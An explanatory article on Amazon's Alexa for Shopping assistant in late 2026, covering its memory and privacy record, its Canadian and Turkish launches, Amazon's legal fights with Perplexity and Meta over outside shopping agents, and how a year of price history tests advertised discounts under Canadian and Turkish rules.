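In Amazon's dishwasher example, a customer types that an E07 error code is flashing, without naming the brand. The assistant has learned from an earlier conversation about detergent that they own a Bosch, so it explains that the code signals a drying problem and suggests fixes. This is convenient, but if the detergent was for the customer's mother's dishwasher, the advice could be for the wrong machine, and the customer would notice only if the reply mentioned Bosch.

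Amazon says the assistant's memory is tied to the logged-in profile, so two adults who use their own profiles should get separate suggestions. Many households probably don't keep profiles separate, however. If a couple shares one login, one person's questions about an anniversary present could show up in the other's gift ideas. Several people may also talk to the same Echo, and Amazon's help page on the shopping assistant doesn't explain how Alexa matches a remark to a profile.

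A profile can also hold facts about people who have never used the assistant. Customers can store details of family members, pets, interests and dietary needs. In another of Amazon's examples, a customer tells Alexa the date of a nephew's fifth birthday. The controls over that information belong to the customer, not to the nephew's parents.

As with Rufus, customers can ask the assistant what information it has about them, including what it has inferred from their conversations, and correct it. The Review Alexa History page lists past interactions, such as shopping conversations, and lets customers manage them. Amazon's help page doesn't say whether deleting the conversation about detergent also removes the information about the Bosch. The safest course is to delete the conversation and then ask again what information Alexa has, though the answer comes from a language model and may not be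 complete.

### Privacy objections and the 2023 settlement

Axios pointed out at the launch that the service relies heavily on Amazon keeping people's shopping and conversation history across devices. This is hard to avoid, since an assistant without that history couldn't help with a task begun the day before. The objection is that people speak more freely at home than in a shop, and the merger lets Amazon use both kinds of conversation to sell them things.

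Amazon's help page tells people who don't want it to use sensitive personal data for the purposes in its privacy notices not to share such data with Alexa. This is honest advice but difficult to follow. A customer can avoid telling Alexa about a pregnancy, but will find it harder to avoid buying vitamins, asking which car seat is safest and discussing names within earshot of a device they also use for the weather. (An Echo is meant to respond only when someone addresses it, but people do address it about such things.)

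Amazon's record on deletion strengthens the objection. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty to settle a case about Alexa. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that Amazon had unlawfully kept children's voice recordings, which were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, and had no effective system for carrying out users' deletion requests. When parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it removed the files from some databases but kept them in others, according to a separate FTC account of the complaint. The FTC also alleged that Amazon had given 30,000 employees access to Alexa recordings and that about half of them had no business need for it, HIPAA Journal reported.

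Amazon disagreed with these claims and settled without admitting wrongdoing. It said that it never sells customers' personal data and that people could view, hear and delete their recordings and transcripts at any time. They could also have Alexa delete recordings automatically after three or 18 months, or choose not to save any. Amazon described these controls before Alexa+ existed, so customers would need to check whether they still apply. Amazon can also profit from the data without selling it, through its own shop and advertising business.

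The allegations concerned older systems and no court tested them, so the settlement doesn't show that Amazon mishandles the memory of its new assistant. They do show why a delete button alone shouldn't reassure anyone, since customers can see that a recording has disappeared from their screen but can't see the other databases. The order that ended the case helps a little. The Justice Department said it forbids Amazon to misrepresent how it keeps or deletes voice and location data and requires it to delete such data when a user asks, so a repeat of the alleged conduct would violate a court order as well as a privacy policy. It is less clear whether those terms cover a typed question about nappies, or a preference that the software inferred from one, because they are about voice, location and children's information.

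### The additions of autumn 2026

In September Amazon let US customers ask the assistant whether an email, text or phone call really came from the company. About 360,000 people a year had been asking customer service the same question. According to Amazon, the assistant consults a catalogue of billions of messages that the company's teams have sent. This is much more reliable than having a language model judge whether a message looks suspicious, because scammers can copy Amazon's style but can't add their messages to its records. Amazon also automatically receives a report of every message that customers submit, and it uses these reports to pursue scammers.

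At the end of October the assistant gained more than 100 everyday actions, as Tom's Guide reported in *Amazon just added 100+ new ways to use Alexa for Shopping*. Most are tasks that customers would otherwise do through the account menus. Customers can build a grocery list, add products to a baby or wedding registry, skip a Subscribe & Save delivery or change how often it comes. They can also ask about an unrecognised charge, a refund or a gift card balance, and update their delivery instructions.

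These are small conveniences, but they let the assistant change more than the cart. Customers can catch a wrong item in the cart at checkout, but they may not notice that the assistant skipped the wrong subscription until they run out of the product, or that it got the delivery instructions wrong until a parcel goes missing. Amazon's guide gives example requests but doesn't specify which changes the assistant confirms before making them, so it helps to read the assistant's reply before closing the app.

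On 6 November, six days before the Canadian announcement, Amazon began letting a small group of US customers shop by text message. Amazon invites them by text, and they accept the terms, link a phone number and message a contact called "Alexa Shopping". The assistant can search, compare products, build carts, complete purchases and send delivery updates. Rijo (2026) observes in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* that most of this already existed in the app. The main change is therefore that customers no longer have to open the app.

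Amazon's examples resemble the texts people send one another. In one, a customer writes that they are out of dog food, need a birthday present for their sister and are low on paper towels, and the assistant works on all three and sends suggestions as it finds them. In another, a customer asks for eggs, bacon, pancake mix and maple syrup within 30 minutes. Customers can also send a photo of a recipe and get a cart with the ingredients.

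However, customers can check less about a product in a text conversation. A product page shows the seller, the size, the reviews and the alternatives, while a text reply can mention only a few products. Rijo raises this mainly as a concern for brands, which will get almost no attention if the assistant leaves them out, but it also affects customers. Someone who wants eggs in half an hour won't mind, but it would be worth opening the app to choose the sister's present.

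Amazon expected to extend the service to millions more customers within weeks. It didn't say whether text shopping requires Prime, whether phone companies' message charges apply or whether the conversations will contain advertising. People without an invitation can join a waiting list, which also signs them up for Amazon's marketing texts. Scammers have an obvious reason to imitate the invitations, which arrive unannounced and ask people to link a phone number to an account that holds their credit card. Customers who receive one can paste it into the September message check before they reply.

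## The Canadian launch of 12 November 2026

Amazon announced Alexa for Shopping in Canada six days after it began its US trial of shopping by text message. The company emailed *iPhone in Canada* a list of the Canadian version's functions, and Blake published it the same day. The list contains most of the US functions for researching and reordering products, but none that keep working or spend money after the customer closes the app.

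| Function | United States | Canada at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered preferences and conversations | Yes | Yes |
| AI overviews in search and on product pages | Yes | Yes |
| Shopping guides and product comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| Cart building and reorders | Yes | Yes |
| Order tracking | Yes | Yes |
| Price History for up to 365 days | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's full store on the Echo Show | Yes | Yes |
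| Price Alerts | Yes | Promised for later |
| Scheduled Actions and "Update Me When" | Yes | Not announced |
| Automatic buying at a target price | Yes | Not announced |
| Shop Direct and Buy for Me | Yes | Not announced |
| Account tasks, such as skipping a subscription delivery | Yes, since October 2026 | Not announced |
| Shopping by text message | By invitation | Not announced |

"Not announced" means Amazon didn't include the function in its launch list. Amazon may still add some of these functions later, as it did in the United States, where it released several months apart.

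MobileSyrup wrote that the Canadian assistant could "buy essential products", which sounds like automatic purchasing. Toneguzzi describes this as reordering household essentials and managing carts, which fits Amazon's list better. Canadians using the app therefore still check out themselves, though voice shopping on the Echo Show may be an exception.

Amazon said Price Alerts would reach Canada in the coming weeks and months. Until then, a Canadian who wants a coffee machine for $300 can see whether it has cost that little in the past year, but has to keep checking the page to catch the next price drop. Blake notes that Canadians typically use outside services such as CamelCamelCamel for this. Automatic buying also depends on watching for a target price, so Amazon will probably not introduce it in Canada before the alerts.

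The account tasks had been available in the United States for only two weeks when the Canadian version launched. All US customers can use them in the app and on the desktop website (Sood, *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*, 2026). Canadians lose little without them, since they can do the same things through the account menus. The absence of Buy for Me matters more, because the Canadian assistant can't complete a purchase from another shop without it. However, Canadian retailers are also less likely to receive the unwanted orders that some US shops complained about.

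### Prime, Echo devices and French

The shopping assistant is free in Canada, as in the United States, but full access to Alexa+ is not. According to *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians* (Quintet, 2026), Prime members get unlimited use of Alexa+ on all compatible devices. Everyone else can use a free, text-only version with usage limits in the Alexa app and on Alexa.com, or pay $27.99 a month plus tax for the full service.

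This may limit what customers without Prime get from the new assistant, because its shared memory draws on conversations with Alexa+. Echo owners who have neither Prime nor a subscription presumably still use the older Alexa, and it is unclear whether that version shares conversations with the shopping assistant. If it doesn't, they will have to pay for the shared memory, even though the assistant itself is free to everyone.

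Requests unrelated to shopping should cause less trouble, because the assistant passes them to the Alexa app or Alexa.com, which both offer the free version. However, a text-only service is of limited use for playing music.

It is also unclear whether Alexa for Shopping supports French, the first language of about a fifth of Canadians. Alexa+ does, so the shopping assistant may too.

A good reply to a question typed in French wouldn't show that Amazon officially supports the language, because language models can often answer in French without official support. Full support would also cover the AI overviews, the shopping guides and the menus around the chat. The assistant would need to work well even when a product's reviews are mostly in English, since a mistranslated size or ingredient is harder to notice than an awkward sentence.

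### Black Friday and Google's checkout

Amazon Canada's Black Friday Week began on 19 November, a week after the announcement. Blake thought price history could be the most useful part of the launch because customers could use it to check the advertised deals. Amazon expected the rollout to take about a week, so the last customers would have received the assistant only around the day the sale started.

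Google had brought its shopping service to Canada eight days before Amazon's announcement. Amazon can't have built its assistant in response, since it had released the US version in May and Rufus had been in Canada since 2024. Google's launch could have influenced the date, but the sale is enough to explain it.

Since 4 November, Google has let Canadians buy products directly in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. The first participants are the sportswear company lululemon, the pharmacy chain Shoppers Drug Mart, the fashion and home retailer Simons and some merchants with online shops on Shopify, according to Toneguzzi's *Google expands AI-powered shopping and direct checkout to Canadian consumers* (2026). Google plans to add more retailers in 2027.

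A customer might ask Gemini for running tights with a phone pocket, compare a few pairs and then buy one from lululemon without opening lululemon's website. This is possible through Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging information between Google's software and the shop's. The shop remains the seller of record, so the customer is buying from lululemon, not Google, and lululemon would normally be responsible for the delivery and any return.

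Google's service therefore goes one step further than Amazon's Canadian version, which stops at the cart. But it launched with only a few retailers, while Amazon's assistant covers a huge catalogue and can look up what the customer bought last time. Amazon's seems better for reordering products such as dog food, and Google's for buying from a participating retailer. Google's retailers have also agreed to take part, which should avoid the complaints about permission that Buy for Me caused in the United States.

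Google argues that moving between websites, apps and search engines makes online shopping tedious and may lead people to abandon their carts. This is a good reason for a shop to join but a weaker one for customers to use the service, because people sometimes abandon a cart after deciding they don't want what is in it.

To show demand, Google cites an October survey of 1,057 Canadians that it conducted with the polling company Angus Reid. Among those planning holiday shopping, 59% intended to use an AI tool to help. That could mean asking a chatbot for gift ideas, so the figure is stronger evidence of demand for help with research than of demand for AI that handles payment.

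### Amazon's policy on other companies' agents

Amazon isn't among the first retailers in Google's Canadian service, and in the United States it has tried to keep other companies' shopping agents out of its store. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts on 29 October that few customers shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great, nor more convenient" than going directly to a retailer. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jassy expects to work with some general-purpose agents but wants Alexa for Shopping to be the main one people use on Amazon.

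Jassy also pointed out that Amazon's assistant already knows a customer's purchase history, address and payment details. Amazon partly creates this advantage itself, since an outside agent could use the same purchase history if Amazon let it into the customer's account.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to prefer its own assistant. Jassy said US customers who use it spend 50% more per order than those who don't. As with Amazon's sales figures for Rufus, the assistant may not be the cause of the higher spending, but Amazon would still want to keep those customers in its own app.

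Advertising is another reason. An agent that goes straight to a suitable product may never show the customer the sponsored ones. Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agent. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, summarises Perplexity's argument that Amazon wants to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling (persuading customers to buy something more expensive). Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter of 2026, less than analysts had forecast, but Jassy said outside agents weren't the cause. He is probably right if as few people use them as he says. The agents would threaten advertising later, if they became popular.

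It isn't certain how widely Amazon will block outside shopping agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports in its headline that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. Jassy's later remark about working with outside agents suggests a more selective policy, perhaps one that admits companies willing to accept Amazon's terms.

### The lawsuit against Perplexity

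Perplexity released its web browser, Comet, in 2025. It runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome, and includes an optional AI assistant that can shop on websites. Appeals court judge Smith explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

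Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products couldn't enter its store, and it repeated this afterwards. The dispute centres on whether Comet should identify itself. Browsers normally send websites a short description of themselves, called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal an active AI agent. Amazon could have used that information to block the agent, so Perplexity had an obvious reason to leave it out. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked Comet.

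On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued within days, accusing Perplexity of disguising automated activity as human browsing and putting customers' data at risk (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity had already rejected Amazon's claims and said Amazon was using its dominance to stifle competition.

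Judge Maxine Chesney initially sided with Amazon, finding "strong evidence" on 9 March 2026 that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues, and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. She had indicated earlier that it was a close call. The ban seems to have had little or no practical effect, because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

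The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's browser, Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without Apple entering Amazon's systems. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, while Comet's assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Both arguments have some merit, since the customer chooses the task and uses their own account, but Perplexity's software decides how to carry it out.

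On 4 August the appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point, and lifted the ban. It reasoned that Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. It also reasoned that the law applies to a person or company that accesses a computer. Smith wrote that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so on the facts before the court, the customer had accessed Amazon with the tool's help. The judges acknowledged that almost no earlier case law existed on AI agents and that the cases the two companies relied on were imperfect comparisons. They also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice" and needlessly hold back a new technology, as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

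Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling decided only whether the temporary ban could stand, so Amazon can still win the case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that conflicted with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the disputed statement is about how Comet communicates with Amazon, the accusation is serious, because the court relied on that description. The new complaint also relies more on contract law, which may suit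 Amazon better because a claim that someone broke the store's terms doesn't depend on who "accessed" a computer under the hacking law.

The case is continuing. The August ruling interprets US federal and California law, so it doesn't settle whether Amazon can exclude outside agents from its Canadian store.

### The block on Meta's Muse

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and Meta declined. Without waiting for the courts, Amazon began blocking Muse on Amazon.com on the evening of 20 September, as Bishop reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). People who had sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use.

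Amazon argues that agents buying from other businesses should identify themselves and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares these agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. The standard is reasonable, although Amazon's own Buy for Me didn't meet it.

The company also complained that Meta had never disclosed that Muse would access the store, that the agent didn't identify itself while browsing, and that it scraped account data and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta hadn't responded publicly to the block when Constantin reported it, but had said when it launched Muse that the agent can use login and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

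Amazon and Meta could both be right about the passwords, because Meta can store them without letting the agent read them. That would reduce the risk of Muse revealing a password in a conversation or typing it into a fraudulent website. Customers would still have to trust Meta to protect the stored passwords, and Amazon would have to deal with any fraudulent orders if someone broke into the storage.

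Amazon's complaint about personalisation is less convincing. The company says outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Someone who always buys the same size or avoids an ingredient could get worse suggestions as a result. But customers can tell an agent about such needs themselves, and some may use one because they don't want Amazon to choose which products they see first.

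## What a year of price history can show about a discount

Price History lets Canadians compare a sale price with what a product cost on Amazon earlier. Customers tap "Price History" on a product page, or ask the assistant, and get a line chart of the product's price over the past 30, 60 or 365 days. Amazon's general guide gives 90 days as the middle option, although a picture in the guide shows a 60-day chart. Amazon says the feature covers hundreds of millions of products.

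Customers can also ask narrower questions, such as Amazon's example, "Was it cheaper last Black Friday?" The chart is safer for exact figures, because a language model writes the answers and Amazon warns that the assistant "may not always get things right".

Amazon began testing price history in Rufus in October 2024, with a limited number of US customers and only 30 days of data. RetailWire's *Will Amazon Benefit by Showing Pricing History?* (2024) repeats Wired's early example of a water filter on sale for $10, half its listed original price of $20. The chart showed that the filter had cost as little as $14 in the previous month, so the saving was closer to 29%, still a good discount but much smaller than the advertised 50%.

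Amazon later added a 90-day view and extended it to a full year on 1 May 2026, at first in the United States, Britain and India, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon expands built-in price history feature to show product prices* (2026). Techwalla's *Amazon Price History Expands to 365 Days* noted that Canadians already had the shorter views. By mid-November Amazon listed nine countries with price history, including Canada but not Turkey. It said that more than 100 million customers had used the feature hundreds of millions of times in 2026. That averages only a few uses per customer, and the figures don't measure how often the chart changed anyone's mind.

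Independent trackers showed Amazon's price history long before Amazon did. CamelCamelCamel has recorded Amazon's prices since 2008, and both it and Keepa offer browser extensions with histories that go back months and sometimes years. Their records are often longer than Amazon's, but Amazon's chart is easier to find because it appears beside the price, and most customers will never install an extension. RetailWire commentator Adam Dumey suspected that Amazon wanted to control what customers consider a good deal and displace more comprehensive tools. He may be right about the motive, but customers can still use the independent trackers alongside Amazon's chart.

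### A discount that depends on the dates

Suppose a television costs $999 for 335 days and $1,299 for the next 30. The seller then returns it to $999 and advertises it as "23% off". The percentage is correct, since the $300 reduction is 23% of $1,299. It may look like a bargain to a customer who sees only the last month of prices, but a full year of prices shows that $999 is the usual price.

| Period before the sale | Lowest price | Average price | Saving at $999, against the average |
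|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $1,299 | $1,299 | 23% |
| 60 days | $999 | $1,149 | 13% |
| 90 days | $999 | $1,099 | 9% |
| 365 days | $999 | About $1,024 | 2.4% |

The 30-day chart shows only $1,299 before the sale, so it appears to confirm the discount. The 60-day chart shows that the discount is misleading, because the television cost $999 a month earlier. The full-year chart shows that $999 is the normal price.

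Even 2.4% overstates the discount, because the month at $1,299 raises the average. A customer could have paid $999 on 335 of the 365 days, so the price on most days is a better guide here than the average.

Which?, a British consumer organisation, found a more extreme example in a real sale. The pharmacy chain Boots was selling an electric toothbrush for £89, with a claimed previous price of £240. Boots had charged £240 on only one day in the previous 12 months, and £95 or less on every other day.

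A longer history isn't always more informative, though. If a manufacturer permanently raised its price eight months ago, the low prices at the start of the chart may never return, and the last few months are a better guide to what the product now usually costs.

### Where the crossed-out price comes from

A reference price is the higher price, usually crossed out, against which a shop advertises a discount. *Strike-Through Pricing and Savings* explains the two that Amazon mostly uses. One is the List Price, the retail price that a manufacturer, supplier or seller suggests. For most products, Amazon shows this price only if, in the past 90 days, customers bought the product on Amazon or other retailers offered it at that price or higher. The period is 180 days for seasonal products such as ski jackets, and books are exempt from the rule.

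The Typical Price is the median that customers paid on Amazon over 90 days, excluding limited-time promotions. (Half of the purchases cost that much or less, and half cost that much or more.)

The List Price and the Typical Price can give opposite results for the same television. If the seller submits $1,299 as the List Price and customers buy some at that price during the expensive month, the "23% off" claim can meet Amazon's standard. The Typical Price would probably be $999, because the television cost that much on 60 of the past 90 days and presumably sold better then. Compared with that price, there is no discount. Customers can tell which price Amazon is using from the label next to the crossed-out number.

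Amazon's "Lowest Price in 30 Days" label would also be accurate for this television but of little use, because it means only that the current price is no higher than the lowest featured offer in that period. Amazon says it works hard to have its deals offer the lowest price in at least the last 30 days, and the television meets that standard by returning to its normal price.

In 2026 Amazon tightened its rules for US sellers to bring reference prices closer to the prices in the chart, according to *Upcoming Improvements to Reference Pricing*. The main change affects products that are almost always on sale. Since 18 May, Amazon has included promotional sales when calculating the Typical Price if the product sold below its non-promotional median price on more than half of the 90 days. Suppose a seller charges $1,299 for 30 of those days and $999 on promotion for the other 60. Without the promotional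 sales, the Typical Price is $1,299, and the seller can keep advertising 23% off. Including them would probably lower the Typical Price to $999.

The List Price rules are weaker. Since April, sellers have had to support a List Price with either a recent offer at another retailer or purchases on Amazon at that price, but the notice sets no minimum number of days or sales. One seller replied that others charged a high price for a single day just to qualify for "phony deals", and sensibly asked Amazon to require purchases by several customers over a longer period.

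Amazon's own chart can show that a List Price is doubtful. In October 2025 the San Diego television station 10News looked up dog treats advertised at 41% off and found that they hadn't sold at the full list price in the previous 90 days and had been cheaper in mid-August. The List Price may still have met Amazon's rules if another retailer had offered the treats at that price.

The same distinction could matter in a US lawsuit over Prime Day discounts. The *Armstrong v Amazon complaint* (2025) accuses Amazon of calculating its discounts from fictional List Prices. It gives the example of headphones sold at 44% off a List Price of $179.95, although Amazon's price had allegedly ranged from $130 to $160. The sale price works out at about $101, so the discount against that range would have been between 22% and 37%. The customers still saved money but say they saved less than Amazon promised.

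Amazon could answer that other retailers charged $179.95, if it has records of such offers. The customers could reply that a high price elsewhere doesn't make the saving on Amazon any larger. *Prime Day Lawsuit Alleges Four-Day Amazon Event Is ‘Rife with Fake Sales’* describes the case as a proposed class action, so the plaintiffs would need a court's permission to represent other customers. The case was still pending in January 2026, according to *Amazon Prime Day Fake Sales Class Action Lawsuit Update* (Levine, 2025).

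In April 2026 a US judge let most of a similar case against the hardware chain Home Depot proceed. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observed that courts generally let such claims proceed at this early stage, so the ruling is weak evidence that the customers will win.

### The legal tests in Canada and Turkey

Canada's Competition Act prohibits misleading claims about a product's ordinary price and gives sellers two ways to justify a reference price. Under the volume test, the seller must have sold a substantial volume of the product at or above that price within a reasonable time before or after making the claim. The Competition Bureau, which enforces the law, generally looks for more than half of sales to be at or above the reference price over 12 months.

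Under the time test, the seller must have offered the product at that price or more, in good faith, for a substantial period recently before or immediately after the claim. The Bureau usually requires more than half of a six-month period, though it may use a shorter period for some products. Passing either test is enough. Since June 2024 the Act has put the burden of proof on the seller.

The television fails the time test for the period before the sale. The seller charged $1,299 on 30 of roughly 182 days, or about 16% of the time. To pass, the seller would have had to keep that price for more than three months. To pass the volume test on past sales, the seller must have sold more televisions in the month at $1,299 than in the other eleven months combined. The chart alone can't prove a breach, because it doesn't show sales volumes and the law also lets the seller rely on the period after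 the claim.

In January 2017, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and $100,000 in costs to settle a Competition Bureau case under these rules about list prices on Amazon.ca. The Bureau had concluded that Amazon relied on suppliers' list prices without verifying them, and that the resulting claims made customers' savings look larger than they were. Amazon's current checks on List Prices address that problem, but they are much easier to pass than the Canadian time test.

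Since amendments took effect in March 2022, Turkey's regulation on commercial advertising and unfair commercial practices has defined the price before a discount as the lowest price the seller charged in the preceding 30 days. For fresh produce and other perishable goods, it is the price immediately before the discount. As in Canada, advertisers have to prove their claims.

The television would pass this test, because its lowest price in the 30 days before the sale was $1,299. If the seller had raised the price for only 29 days, the period would include a day at $999 and there would be no discount under the rule. The Turkish rule is simpler to check and stops sellers from creating a discount with a very brief price rise, but a seller can get around it by keeping the price high for the full 30 days. Turkey has amended the regulation several times, so the period may have changed, though the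 television would also pass with a shorter one.

### What the chart records and leaves out

Many sellers can offer the same product on Amazon, but the chart records only the lowest Featured Offer price each day, according to Amazon's notice to US sellers. Amazon displays the featured offer prominently on the product page and chooses it by total price with delivery, delivery speed, customer service and reliability. The cheapest seller's price may therefore never appear in the chart. A sudden fall could also mean that Amazon featured a different seller, even if nobody cut their price.

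Because the chart uses each day's lowest price, an offer that lasted an hour could look like it was available all day. A customer might then reject a reasonable price while waiting for one that almost nobody could get.

Members' prices create a similar problem. Amazon's *Product Pricing API and Notifications FAQ*, a guide for software developers, says that Amazon can feature different offers to Prime members and other customers, but not which offer goes into the chart. A seller posting as Seller_9lJpo87X0RehK complained that the chart included an unlabelled Prime Day price of $223.19 for a product that normally cost $259.99. If the seller is right, a Canadian without Prime could see a low price they were never eligible for. The seller wanted Amazon to label such prices, which would help customers too.

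Amazon's guide to price history doesn't mention coupons either. A participant in the seller forum thread *How coupons impact pricing history and eligibility for Prime Exclusive Discounts (PED)* quotes an Amazon rule that counts all deals and promotional prices from every seller. That rule determines which products qualify for Prime discounts, not what the chart shows. If the chart leaves coupons out, a product that had a $20 coupon last month will appear to have cost $20 more than coupon users paid, and today's price will look better by comparison than it should.

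It is also unclear how delivery charges affect the chart. Seller_kWzASERYhgus6 objected that the chart showed a fluctuating price and the words "seller added shipping costs", although neither the price nor the shipping charge had changed in 30 days. Another seller pointed out that the product did have a $6.83 shipping charge, which explains the wording but not the fluctuation. Amazon's representative only asked the seller to open a support case.

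New models make prices harder to compare. Two televisions of the same size may come from different years, and a tablet with less storage will cost less. GeekRadar's *What a year of UK prices says about buying a TV* (2026) advises shoppers to check a television's complete model code and to compare tablets with the same storage and mobile connectivity. A product released in September can't have a full year of price history, so its predecessor's prices may be more useful.

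The chart shows only Amazon's prices, so a product at its lowest price of the year there may still cost less at another shop. Google Shopping's price history covers several retailers. In RetailWire's example, a toaster oven had cost between $35 and $58 across the web over three months, and Walmart had the lowest current price at $39.99.

California's attorney general alleges that Amazon pushes companies to raise prices at other shops. The attorney general's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) calls this a price-fixing scheme and gives a trial date of 19 January 2027. If the allegation is true, a higher price elsewhere is weaker evidence that Amazon's price is good, and could even help a seller justify an inflated List Price.

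Amazon both sells the product and supplies the chart, so it benefits when a customer sees a low point and buys. But falsifying the data would be risky because independent trackers record many of the same prices. Customers making an expensive purchase can compare Amazon's chart with Keepa or CamelCamelCamel. A difference wouldn't necessarily mean Amazon's chart is wrong, since a tracker may follow a different seller's offer.

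### How often a sale price is the year's lowest

The best recent evidence comes from Britain. Which? recorded 756 home, technology and health products on sale at Amazon and seven other retailers on Black Friday 2025, and collected more than 250,000 prices. It compared each product's price in the four weeks around Black Friday with its prices over the six months on either side. The results, which Walsh reported in *Just one in five Black Friday deals genuine bargains* on 24 November 2026, were less alarming than the title suggests:

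- 22% of products were cheaper during the sale than at any other time.
- 44% matched their lowest price from the rest of the year.
- The remaining 34% were cheaper at another time.

About two-thirds of the products were therefore at their lowest price of the year, but most of those prices weren't unique to the sale. Customers who bought one of the 44% that were also available at that price at other times got a good price, but they had no reason to hurry.

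A price history chart couldn't have shown customers all of the poor deals. Of the 756 products, 27% were cheaper at some point in the six months after the sale, so only about 7% were cheaper before it but not afterwards. Some of the 27% had also been cheaper before the sale, which a chart would have shown. For the rest, a customer looking at the chart on Black Friday would have seen the lowest price so far and couldn't have known that it would fall further.

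The results also varied by product. GeekRadar reports that 51% of the televisions were cheaper outside the sale, compared with 14% of the tablets. This may be because new televisions usually arrive in spring, when shops want to clear the old ones. A separate Which? analysis of four retailers over two years found the lowest average television prices from April to July. Waiting until then suits customers who will accept whichever models are left.

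In an earlier study, Which? found a Samsung television for £1,039 at the electrical retailer AO on Black Friday. The price fell to £999 the next day. Over the following six months, the television was cheaper than its Black Friday price on 134 days, at one point costing £759.

These percentages measure how often a better price was available, whether the difference was £1 or £250. They also combine Amazon with other retailers in Britain, and Amazon's results in Canada could be better or worse. Even so, they are a good reason not to treat the end of a sale as a deadline, particularly for televisions.

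Price Alerts, which Amazon has promised Canadians, are useful for this kind of waiting, and the chart can help customers choose a target price. In the television example, a customer who asked during the expensive month for an alert at 20% off could receive one when the price merely returned to normal. A target of $950 would require a real reduction. The year's lowest price may be too ambitious a target if it lasted one day or was only for Prime members.

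An alert on Amazon also won't catch a better offer at another shop. John Lewis, a British department store, sold a 48-inch television for £999 on Black Friday 2025 and cut it to £749 on Christmas Eve to match a rival.

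## The Turkish beta, November 2026

Amazon opened its Turkish beta before announcing it, though the exact opening date is unclear. On 6 November, Turkey's state-run news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported in *Amazon Türkiye, e-Ticaret Standartları Endeksi'nin sonuçlarını paylaştı* that Amazon had recently made Alexa for Shopping available to all its customers in the country. Amazon Turkey announced the beta on 12 November, the day of the Canadian launch. The agency's phrase "all its customers" suggests that a smaller group may have had the assistant first, as in the United Arab Emirates.

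### What the beta does

Customers in Turkey can chat with the assistant in the app or on the website to research and compare products and get recommendations. Temür writes that it helps at every stage of shopping, "from product discovery to comparison", a range that doesn't include adding items to the cart or checking out.

Amazon described the Turkish beta in nearly the same words as its beta in the Emirates, so its examples for the Emirates are the best guide to how the Turkish one works. A customer in the Emirates can ask what to look for in an air fryer and get an explanation of capacity, wattage and ease of cleaning, along with suggested products. Someone choosing between two pairs of wireless earbuds can get a summary of their features, prices and reviews. Amazon said the answers combine its own product information and customer reviews with information from elsewhere on the web. The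 Turkish beta probably handles similar questions, though Amazon may have set it up differently.

Another example is a request for a present for a 10-year-old who loves science. The request includes the child's age and interests, so the assistant can answer it without remembering anything. A customer shopping for the same child next year would have to repeat these details, unless the Turkish version also has a memory.

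It is unclear whether the Turkish beta included memory, cart filling or reordering. Anadolu Ajansı doesn't mention them, but it describes the assistant in only two sentences and could easily have left something out. There is better evidence that the beta lacked price history, since Turkey wasn't on the list of nine countries where Amazon offered that feature in mid-November.

Customers can check whether the assistant adds products to the cart by asking it to add one and then opening the cart. The reply alone isn't enough evidence, because a language model without access to the cart can still write that it has added something.

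Turkish readers could easily expect more from the beta than it offers. Two weeks before the announcement, *Alexa, alışveriş listelerini yönetmeye başladı* (Küstür, 2026) described the everyday actions that Amazon had just added to Alexa for Shopping. Küstür made clear that these were for users in the United States, but the product has the same name there and in Turkey.

### Alexa in a country without Turkish Alexa

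Amazon also launched the assistant in Germany and Austria on 12 November. Hesse (2026) reported in *Alexa für Shopping* that the German version can use a customer's past orders, personal preferences and conversations with Alexa+. As in Canada, it is free and requires neither Prime nor an Echo.

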